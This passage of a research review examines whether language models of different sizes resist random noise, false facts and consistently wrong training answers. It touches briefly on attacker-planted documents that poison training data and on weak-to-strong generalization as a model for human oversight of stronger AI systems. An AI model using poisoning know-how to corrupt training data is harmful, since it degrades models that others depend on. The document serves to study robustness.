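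In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained models too briefly and with poorly tuned settings. They trained one-layer networks on up to 49,920 random facts, showed them each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest network that could recall every one. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, so each doubling of the facts added about the same amount of width.

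This challenges the two-bit rule less than it seems to, because Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately. The table holds a row of numbers for every person, place or relation in the data, and it grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters rose much faster than the width. They also found that networks could store more facts when the facts followed rules, such as when "A is related to B" always came with "B is related to A". Random errors should therefore take more capacity to store than other kinds of noise.

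### Ten million random facts

As an illustration, suppose that a training set contains ten million random false facts of 20 bits each. Twenty bits is about the information needed to pick one answer out of a million. Storing all the facts would take 200 million bits. At two bits per parameter, they would use up the following share of a model's capacity:

| Parameters | Capacity (bits) | Share taken by the false facts |
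|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200 million | 100% |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 10% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1% |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.1% |

Premise 3 is most convincing here. Noise would fill the smallest model's capacity, leaving no room for true information, but would hardly affect the largest model.

But the table gives an upper bound, because it assumes that the model stores every false fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach two bits per parameter, while a mistake on a single web page gets only one or two exposures. A myth repeated on thousands of pages comes closer to the bound, and documents that an attacker plants in bulk might too.

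The arithmetic also depends on how much noise the web contains. SmolLM2's developers collected about 5.5 trillion tokens of training text. If 1% of that text were random tokens of 15 bits each, it would contain more than 800 billion bits of noise. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, can hold about 3.4 billion bits, and a model with 100 billion parameters can hold 200 billion. Both would have to leave most of the noise unlearned, so the larger model can't be tolerating it by storing it in spare parameters.

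### Junk that models barely learned

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how well models learn useful facts when the training text includes junk. One-eighth of the text consisted of biographies that the models saw at least 100 times each. The rest described 100 million other invented people, so each appeared very rarely. This junk was nearly useless to learn, like the serial numbers of random products, but it was not false. The table shows how much the models stored from the useful biographies, compared with models that saw the same facts 100 times without junk.

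| The other seven-eighths of the text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |

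In the first row, the models were trained on the useful facts just as often as before but stored a twentieth as much. This is probably the most alarming result on noise in pretraining, and it seems to strongly support premise 3.

However, the junk mainly slowed learning down rather than using up space. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the models learned a negligible amount from it. With 200,000 useful people, the mixture would contain 140 million junk biographies, an average of 1.4 for each junk person. (The paper gives 0.2, apparently leaving out the factor of seven.) Further training on the same mixture also raised useful knowledge from 5% to 77%, which should not have happened if junk had filled the parameters. Junk may have taken up some space in the longest runs, where each junk person appeared about 14 times. Those models stored less than half of what models store after 1,000 exposures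 without junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li raised the stored knowledge tenfold, without adding any capacity, by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. A developer could similarly put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. The models picked up from the statistics of the text alone that whatever followed the token was worth learning, which suggests that a network can treat good and bad data differently without the silent reasoning in premise 2.

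All these models had 500 million parameters or fewer. The reported losses cover the whole range of sizes together, so they don't show whether the smallest models were harmed most.

### What noise adds to the loss

A model learns much more from text than isolated facts, and its loss on clean text is a broader measure of the damage. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to a standard formula for predicting loss:

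loss = A / Nᵅ + B / (Dᵝ × Qᵞ) + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Q is the share of training samples without added noise, so it is 1 for clean data and 0.5 if half the samples are noisy. The other letters are constants to be estimated. The first term shrinks as models grow, the second shrinks with more or cleaner text, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset get.

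To estimate the constants, Subramanyam and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters, based on its published dimensions. In each damaged sample, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. The table shows the average loss on clean text over three runs.

| Training tokens | All samples clean | Half the samples damaged | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
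| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 |

An increase of 0.13 nats per token makes the correct next token about 12% less probable on average, which is a modest drop given that half the samples were damaged.

The fitted γ was 0.40 for this model and 0.17 for a 133-million-parameter model that translated English into German. Simple theories of noisy data predict a value of 1 or more, and 2 for labels flipped at random. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption better than theory predicts, perhaps because a corrupted sample still contains useful context.

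That conclusion holds for translation but is doubtful for language modelling. The theories predict how noise reduces the effective amount of data, which we can write as D × Qᵏ. In the formula, loss depends on the amount of data raised to the power β. The exponent to compare with theory is therefore not γ but k = γ / β, a relationship that also appears in the paper's own appendix:

- For translation, k = 0.173 / 0.250, or about 0.7. A training set with half its samples damaged is worth about 62% of a clean one.
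- For language modelling, k = 0.401 / 0.396, or about 1. The same amount of damage leaves 50%, as if the researchers had deleted the damaged samples.

So the language model learned almost nothing from the damaged samples, although half their tokens were intact. But the samples did little harm beyond the loss of the data, at least in the smaller training sets. With 10 billion tokens, the actual increase was 0.09, compared with the 0.05 predicted by the fitted formula.

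That gap is interesting because developers of small models also train them on a lot of text for their size. The gap could mean that the model was using some of its limited capacity on the noise, as premise 3 would suggest, or that it had learned to assign a little probability to random tokens even in clean text, which a model of any size might do.

Training larger models on the same data would help to separate these explanations, but Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task. They assume in their formula that a given amount of noise adds the same loss to a model of any size, since the term containing Q does not contain N. If that is right, premise 3 fails, but their experiments could not test the assumption.

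### Practising on synthetic sequences

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short period of training on synthetic data before pretraining makes a model more resistant to noise. They used models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters and added noise by replacing whole training sequences with random tokens.

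The practice text came from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older type of network that produces a sequence one token at a time while updating a memory. The method has three steps:

1. Set up 1,000 small RNNs with random weights and leave them untrained.
2. Have them generate sequences. These look like gibberish, but each token depends on the ones before it.
3. Train the language model on these sequences, for 500 steps at the smaller size, before starting ordinary pretraining.

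The table gives the 160-million-parameter model's loss on clean text after 10,000 steps of pretraining.

| Random sequences in pretraining | No practice | After practice on RNN sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 |

Practice lowered the loss even without noise, so not all of the improvement is resistance to noise. Replacing half the sequences added 0.191 to the loss of the unpractised model and 0.158 to that of the practised one. Practice removed about a sixth of this increase, and since both models had the same number of parameters, that sixth can't have been due to a lack of capacity.

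The benefit appears to come from how the models handle noise during pretraining. As unpractised models trained, they increasingly drew on random tokens when processing other random tokens, as if one could help to predict the next. Practised models did this more at first but soon did it less, mainly in their later layers. Simpler practice text, which matched the RNN sequences only in how often single tokens, pairs or triplets occurred, brought almost no benefit.

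At 1 billion parameters, practice on 65 million synthetic tokens reduced the loss by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, the practised model needed 49% fewer pretraining tokens to match the unpractised model's final loss. But these runs were short, and the larger model processed fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with more than 6,000 for SmolLM2. When Guo and colleagues doubled the length of pretraining for the smaller model, the advantage at 50% noise fell from 0.057 to 0.031, so it might be negligible in a full-length run.

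The longer runs also show that most of the damage comes from missing clean text. A run of 20,000 steps with 50% noise contains as much clean text as a run of 10,000 steps without noise. The unpractised model's loss was 3.656 with noise and 3.627 without it. Noise therefore increased the loss by only about 0.03 when the amount of clean text was the same, compared with 0.191 when both runs lasted 10,000 steps.

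This is much milder than the twentyfold loss in the junk experiment. One likely reason is that random tokens are easy to recognise, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk looked exactly like the useful biographies until they marked the useful ones. If so, a model's ability to distinguish noise from useful text matters more than its capacity to store the noise.

Guo and colleagues' results do not settle whether noise harms small models more, because the two model sizes differed in training length and mostly in noise levels. Both sizes were trained with 10% noise, however, and were tested on predicting the last word of a passage. The test was scored by perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Noise raised perplexity from 114 to 142 for the 1-billion-parameter model but left it at 405 for the smaller one. This is at most a hint of the opposite of what premise 3 predicts,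 because the smaller model's scores varied by more than 40 between runs.

### Larger models diverge more often

Divergence, in which the loss climbs and stays high, is one kind of damage from noise that clearly increases with model size. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters on text with random tokens inserted, repeating each experiment 20 times with different random starting points. Larger models diverged more often at any given share of noise. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

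Depth affected training stability more than the number of parameters did. Widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had little effect. Going from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width made the model far less stable, though it only grew from 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters. The 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs when just 5% of its tokens were noise. Mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

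The type of noise mattered too. Random tokens drawn from a set of only five caused more divergence than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, regardless of whether the five were common or rare. Inserting noise between the clean tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them. Zhang and colleagues used the most harmful combination to compare model sizes, so ordinary web noise may well cause fewer failures.

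The trouble shows up in attention. To decide how much one position in the text should draw on another, the network computes a score:

score = (q · k) / √d

Here q and k are lists of d numbers computed at each position, and q · k is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If one score becomes much larger than the rest, the position draws on only one other position, which can destabilise training. In the noisy settings where some runs diverged, the largest scores exceeded about 1,800 early in training. Learning rates that are too high cause divergence at scores above about 4,000, so a developer can use the scores to tell whether noise or the learning rate is making a run fail.

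A simple remedy called QK-layernorm rescales q and k before the network multiplies them. At 70% noise, all 20 runs of a 540-million-parameter model diverged without it, and none did with it.

These results support premise 4's warning against relying on small experiments, but they contradict the idea that large models tolerate noise better, at least for this kind of failure.

Noise can also make a model learn less without making its training diverge. Among the 540-million-parameter runs that stayed stable, those with more noise ended with a higher loss on clean tokens. QK-layernorm prevents divergence, but Zhang and colleagues found that cleaning the data gave the best results. They compared these losses only at 540 million parameters. Testing Premise 3 requires the same comparison across sizes, which researchers could make by training all four of Zhang and colleagues' main models with QK-layernorm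 at several noise levels.

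## Whether models favour the correct answer when training data disagree

Random tokens are easy to recognise as noise, but a false sum looks like a true one. According to premise 2, a model needs latent reasoning to tell true sums from false ones. Yet a network with only about 145,000 parameters can learn to favour the correct answer when the errors in its training data are random. When the errors follow one consistent rule, language models usually don't favour the correct answer, even at 3 billion parameters.

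### Why random errors cancel out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. Networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters learned at least 99% of the random labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Capacity was not a constraint, since random labels for the 50,000 training pictures come to about 166,000 bits, or less than 0.15 bits per parameter. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still memorised all of them, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

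In that experiment, more noise also meant fewer correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correct labels and added random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network recognised 91% of new digits after training with 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels on pictures of a 7, for example, were "7", and each other digit made up about 9.9%.

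That small lead is enough because of how training works. Each example raises the score of its own label and lowers the scores of the others. Over many examples, the average push on a label's score is:

push = share of examples with that label − probability the network gives it

If the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 10%, training gives the right digit a push of +0.9 points and each wrong digit a push of −0.1. The random labels nearly cancel out, leaving a net push towards the right answer. The pushes stop when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, with the right digit at 10.9%. A network that copies these frequencies exactly, without filtering out wrong labels, is therefore still right whenever it picks the most probable digit.

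Consistent errors don't cancel out. If every wrong label on a 7 is a "1", all the wrong examples support the same answer, and the two answers tie once the wrong examples are as common as the right ones. Rolnick and colleagues tested this with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, gradually making one wrong digit more common among the noisy labels. Accuracy barely changed until that digit was almost as common as the right one.

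Cancellation also requires a lot of clean data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Larger batches also helped, a batch being the group of examples that a network averages over before each update.

These image experiments gave conflicting results on whether size helps. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, but their networks also differed in design. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, varied the width of otherwise similar networks. When noise was high enough relative to the amount of data, networks of intermediate width did best, in some cases with only 20% of labels wrong. In their theoretical model, the error from fitting noise grows with width and shrinks with more training data. Nakkiran,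 Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, had already found that performance can get worse and then better as networks grow. Errors peak when a network is just large enough to fit its training set, and *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) cites evidence that label noise makes the peak higher.

### Better answers without filtering

The same arithmetic applies to language models. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and replaced half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. They kept the amount of correct text constant by training for longer. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase.

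If half the targets are random, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives each correct token about half the probability it otherwise would. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The measured increase was 0.72, so the model had apparently learned the text almost as well as before, but there is no sign that it filtered out the errors. Peng and Jin could train at this noise level only with batches twelve times the ordinary size.

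A model that copies the frequencies in its training data can still give better answers than the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained 50-million-parameter transformers on human chess games. A model that had seen only players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. Choosing that move works like a majority vote, because weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model can't outperform the best player it learned from if it picks moves in proportion to their learned probabilities.

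The vote fails if everyone makes the same mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists uncorrelated errors as a condition for the vote to work. A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the games.

Accuracy therefore can't show whether a model filters.

### A fair score for contradictory data

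Krestnikov tested for filtering with mathematics problems that a program can generate and check, such as simplifying expressions, factoring and solving equations. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random version, a wrong solution contains a slip such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent version, it follows a false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

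The usual way to score such a model is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer. This can make a model that only copies frequencies look as if it prefers the truth. Suppose that the correct answer has a frequency of 50% and ten different wrong answers have 5% each. In a comparison with any one of the wrong answers, the correct answer gets:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 91%

With n equally common wrong answers, the score is n / (n + 1), so it rises with the variety of errors even if the model has no preference. Pair accuracy, which counts how often the correct answer is more probable than the wrong one, would be 100% in this example.

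The share defined earlier, which Krestnikov calls the aggregate share, avoids this problem because it counts all the wrong answers together. In this example it is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, as it should be for a model that only copies frequencies.

The size of a model's preference for the correct answer depends heavily on how it is measured. At 86 million parameters, with random errors, the correct answer had an aggregate share of 59.0%. Its share against a single wrong answer was 77.6%, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. The pairwise measures therefore exaggerated the model's preference, measured as the margin above 50%, by a factor of three to four.

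### Results up to 86 million parameters

A second corpus contains each problem only once, with a correct solution for half the problems and a wrong one for the rest. The table gives the aggregate share of the correct answer for four sizes of a GPT-2-like model.

| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors (%) | Second corpus, random errors (%) | Second corpus, coherent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
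| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

With random errors, models with 86 million parameters show filtering on both corpora. Smaller models show no sign of it on the main corpus, but on the second it appears at 12 million parameters. The model size at which filtering begins therefore depends on how the training data present the contradiction.

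The 18.6% does not mean that the smallest model favoured wrong answers, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many possible answers, nearly all of them wrong. With one correct answer and 18 wrong ones, guessing would give a share of about 5%. Krestnikov measured this bias by training models on a related set of problems with no errors, where the share should be close to 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. Training on contradictory solutions might increase the bias, so the smaller models could have a weak preference for correct answers that this measure can't detect.

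Their written answers do differ. When Krestnikov had the models solve problems by always choosing the most probable next token, those trained with random errors did better at every size than those trained with coherent errors. They solved 31% of the problems compared with 21% at 3.5 million parameters, and 53% compared with 36% at 86 million. As with the chess models, this could happen without filtering, because random errors spread probability across many different wrong answers.

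With heavier noise, the model with 86 million parameters also gave the correct answer more often than its frequency in the training data. There were four random errors for every correct solution, so a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share. The actual share was 36%, or 31% on problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long.

With coherent errors, the share was about 50% on the second corpus and slightly lower on the main one. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall to length, since the false solutions were usually a little shorter and models tend to give shorter texts a higher probability. When the false rule was more common than the true one, the models followed it. A 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pairwise scoring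 is fair here because each problem has only one possible false answer.

### No growth from 418 million to 3 billion

Krestnikov then trained larger models, which use the Qwen3 design, on 500,000 texts and tested them on problems that were not in the training data. The figures cover only problems with right and wrong solutions of equal length. The last column shows results for a third kind of error, which comes from a pattern in the problem.

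| Parameters | Random errors (%) | Coherent errors (%) | Errors with a learnable pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8 | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| 474 million | 54.9 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5 | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6 | 49.3 | 43.7 |

A sevenfold increase in model size made almost no difference in any column. If resistance to false training examples grew with scale, the random-error column should rise, but it stays between 54% and 57%. The larger models may have been undertrained, however, because every model received the same number of training steps, which covered less than half of the texts.

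Below 418 million parameters, differences in network design make the effect of size harder to isolate. On the same test, GPT-2-like models rose from 15% at 3.5 million parameters to 48.5% at 202 million, and a 413-million-parameter version reached 51.2%. The Qwen3 version, which is almost the same size, scored 56.8%. A reader who looked only at size could mistake this difference for a threshold at about 400 million parameters.

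The 86-million-parameter model's share was only 45.5% on this test, compared with about 59% on both earlier corpora. This may be partly because it had not fully learned the mathematics, since a model of the same size trained without errors reached only 91%. The 59% result therefore shows that a model this small can filter out errors, but not that it usually does.

### Errors that a model can predict

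In the random condition, each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers. In the learnable condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined how far off the wrong answer was. For instance, if that number ended in 3, the answer might always be 4 too high, and if it ended in 7, always 2 too low.

This lowered the correct answer's share from about 55% to about 43%, but the model had learned the pattern only partly. At 474 million parameters, it still favoured the correct answer by about 65% to 35% over the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Together these figures imply that the model gave roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and a third to the other wrong ones.

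Krestnikov then made the pattern harder to learn. When it depended on two or three digits, the share was about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned it, so the errors affected the models much as random ones did, even though they followed a fixed rule. At 474 million parameters the share was 54.8%, almost the same as with random errors. The effect of an error depends on whether a given model can predict it, and a larger model might be able to predict more of them.

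Krestnikov cautions that when the share is below 50%, the model may have moved towards the false system or become less sure of the correct answer. The saved results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the two sets of training problems were not identical.

### An exception and three withdrawn claims

One consistent error does not fit the pattern. In a separate experiment, Krestnikov used false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The simplest rule should have behaved like the other coherent errors, but the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% at 3.5 and 12 million. This rule spoiled only one step of the solution, which may have helped the models favour the correct answer, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So models can filter out even a consistent error, and here the smaller models filtered more.

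The paper's title comes from the idea that training compresses data. True mathematics follows a few short rules, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one, so a model that compresses well should favour the truth. The first version, from March 2026, made three claims that Krestnikov has since withdrawn:

- The preference for truth increases with the complexity of the false system.
- Models prefer coherent errors to the truth.
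- Models of every size filter random errors.

The first claim depended on pairwise scoring. When Krestnikov increased the number of competing false rules from two to ten, pair accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, but the aggregate share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The second claim came from the difference in length, and the third does not hold under the fairer measure. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than an established cause.

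### Does filtering need latent reasoning?

Premise 2 is wrong for random errors. The clearest counterexample is a network much smaller than Krestnikov's models. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, or about 145,000 parameters, on addition modulo 97, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They trained it on half of the 9,409 possible sums and replaced 35% of the training answers with random numbers.

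The network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly every new sum right. One group of units stored the errors and another did the addition. When the researchers removed the first group, the network stopped giving the memorised wrong answers but could still add. They then trained it with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights so that only useful ones stay large. After that, it gave the correct answer even to sums that had appeared in training only with a wrong one. Single-layer transformers could also do this.

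A network can favour the correct answer without judging individual examples, because correct sums all strengthen the same rule while random errors do not reinforce one another. The 86-million-parameter models must do some calculation in their hidden states to favour a correct solution, but far less than multi-step latent reasoning would require. When they wrote their own solutions, they got none of the multi-step arithmetic problems right.

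A weaker version of premise 2 is still plausible. A model can filter a random error only if it has learned the rule that the error breaks, and larger models can probably learn more rules. Size would then help gradually, one subject at a time, with no need for a threshold.

Reasoning could matter more when errors are coherent, because a model can't use frequency to choose between two equally common rules. It would need other evidence, such as a calculation that works only if the answer is correct. Krestnikov added such checks to problems with coherent errors, and pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51% to 61% at 86 million. These results are only pairwise, without the aggregate share, but they suggest that even tiny models can benefit from a cross-check in the training text. Nobody has run this experiment on a model with over 100 billion parameters, so it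 is unknown whether one that large could supply the check itself.

### From mathematics to natural text

Errors are easier to filter out in mathematics than in most subjects, because one rule determines many answers. Most facts don't follow from such a rule. Knowing the capitals of a hundred countries does not help a model work out the next one, so it has to rely on how often it has read each answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether OLMo, an open language model, recalls it correctly. If a false claim is as common as the true one, the model may have no rule for choosing between them.

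Krestnikov also ran the experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs, swapping names, places and dates. When each name always had the same replacement, models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters favoured the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so here too they did not favour the truth over consistent errors. Random replacements could not be scored fairly because even paragraphs with only one name to replace had about 2,800 possible wrong versions. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version only 5.6% of the probability.

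On the web, however, a page with one false claim is more likely to contain others. Krestnikov's larger experiment removes this clue, because each text is correct with a probability of one half, whether or not the previous one was. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a simplified transformer on data in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. With only one layer, the model learned to represent the difference between true and false because this helped it predict what came next.

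## Fine-tuning on wrong answers and planted examples

In fine-tuning experiments with ordinary wrong answers, the effect of model size depends on the task and the type of error, but larger models have more often been the vulnerable ones when the data contains planted examples. These results don't fit the pattern expected if premise 4 is right, which is that any protection a model gets from its earlier training should grow with size, so that large models tolerate noise that damages small ones.

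### Reversed and irrelevant answers

Scaria and colleagues fine-tuned 23 models from six families, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training responses and then asked the models 2,018 questions, many of them about science, history and geography. A language model judged the answers, but the researchers restored reversed text to its normal order before it judged accuracy, so a model could get full credit for writing the right answer backwards.

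When a quarter of the training responses had their letters reversed, the models wrote nearly all their answers backwards, and almost none were correct. When the word order was reversed instead, they adopted the pattern just as readily but still got about 45% right. Scaria and colleagues attribute the difference to tokens. Reversing word order leaves most tokens intact, while reversing letters breaks them into unfamiliar fragments. The near-zero score probably reflects how hard it is for these models to spell backwards more than any loss of knowledge.

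It is less clear why the models reversed nearly all their answers when three-quarters of their training responses were normal. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would reverse only a quarter.

Two models did better with reversed letters. At 25% corruption, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 47.0%, compared with 0.25% for its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B scored 25.2%. Both models' scores collapsed at higher levels of corruption. The base Llama model may have been slower to learn to reverse its answers. When the researchers reversed the letters in its answers, the results shared less wording with the reference answers at 25% corruption than at 75% (1.7 against 9.3 on METEOR, a measure of overlap). That would happen if many of its answers at 25% had already been in the correct order.

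Model size had no consistent effect. With reversed word order, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 3 billion, but the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did worse than the 270-million-parameter one.

Irrelevant answers did much less damage. When 25% of questions were paired with the answer to a different question, average accuracy was about 80%. At 75%, the models still mostly stayed on topic, and their answers became completely unrelated to the questions only when every training answer was irrelevant. This is probably because mismatched answers, like random errors in sums, don't form a consistent pattern that the model could learn instead, while the remaining good answers all train it to respond to the question.

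### The "capability curse"

Counterfactual answers are wrong in a consistent way. For example, a counterfactual response to a question about the three largest countries by area might list Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino. Models trained on such responses gave counterfactual answers about 70% of the time, and their accuracy fell to about 25%. In the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed the pattern more often than smaller ones. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse" because the models that are best at following instructions are also best at learning to give wrong answers.

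They also report that the best models, such as Phi-4-mini, lost the most accuracy. Much of this is because they started with higher accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4-mini answered 96.6% of the questions correctly, while the smallest Gemma 3 answered 42.1%. If both fell to the average of 25%, Phi-4-mini would lose about 72 points and the small Gemma only 17, even though their final accuracy would be the same.

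This can't explain why larger models follow the pattern more often, but whether that is a weakness depends on the training data. When every response is counterfactual, nothing in the fine-tuning data indicates that the user wants the truth, and a model that gives opposite answers has learned what its trainers taught it. This takes some skill, since a model has to understand the question and know some geography to list the smallest countries when asked for the largest.

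When only a quarter of the responses are counterfactual, following them looks more like a weakness, because the other three-quarters show the model what a good answer is. Many of the models already followed the counterfactual pattern closely at that proportion.

Scaria and colleagues compared the models they trained on corrupted data with the instruction-tuned models as released. They didn't also fine-tune the released models on the clean version of the data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the errors. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters, so the results can't show how much better or worse a large model would do.

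### Students that outperform their teachers

In another line of research, larger models are trained on a smaller model's mistakes and end up making fewer of them. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on a task with correct labels.
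2. Have the teacher label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Test the student against the correct answers.

A student that learned to imitate its teacher perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. Burns and colleagues found that students can do better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right only 70% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the two models know different things. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on

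1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 88%

of the questions, which leaves plenty of room above 70%. If the student knew nothing that the teacher didn't, there would be no such room.

Theoretical work describes when this should happen. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three mechanisms in simple models. In one, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the difficult ones from its own broader pretraining. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified case in which the teacher's labels are little better than guesses, and find that the student either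 generalises well or ends up guessing too, depending on the conditions.

Lang and colleagues' condition helps reconcile these results with the capability curse. A weak teacher's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge, and a student would have to learn where those gaps are to reproduce them. The correct rule is easier to learn because it accounts for most of the labels and the student often knows it already. Counterfactual answers are easier to fit than a weak teacher's mistakes, because a capable model can produce them all by applying one rule, "give the opposite", to what it already knows. Larger models are better at finding a pattern that explains their training data, so they tend to learn the correct rule from a weak teacher's labels and the reversed one from counterfactual answers.

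The distinction is not absolute, since a student can also learn to imitate its teacher's errors, a problem Burns and colleagues studied. The student also doesn't need to be very large. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* pairs teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion.

### Bad advice in a frontier model

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples from one of four fields, varying the share of incorrect answers from 10% to 90%. Some errors were obvious, such as advice that home insurance never covers fire damage. Others were subtle, such as the claim that an American patent still goes to the first person to invent something (it now goes to the first to file). The table shows how many answers to about 100 test questions a language model judged poor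 or dangerous.

| Incorrect training answers | Code, obvious errors | Finance, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

According to the paper's abstract, 10% to 25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but according to its results section, the effect is insignificant. The counts of bad answers support the results section. They barely rose when up to a quarter of the training answers were wrong, and rose steeply only when wrong answers outnumbered right ones.

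The number of excellent answers fell sharply. In finance, it went from 89 for the original model to 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. But it was 17 with 50% errors, so the errors probably didn't cause the drop. The model may have picked up a plainer style from the new data. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone would have settled this, but the study didn't test that.

Even after fine-tuning on three wrong answers for every right one, GPT-4o gave bad answers to only 10% to 57% of the questions in the table. It may have relied on what it had learned in pretraining, or the wrong answers may have been too varied to reinforce one another.

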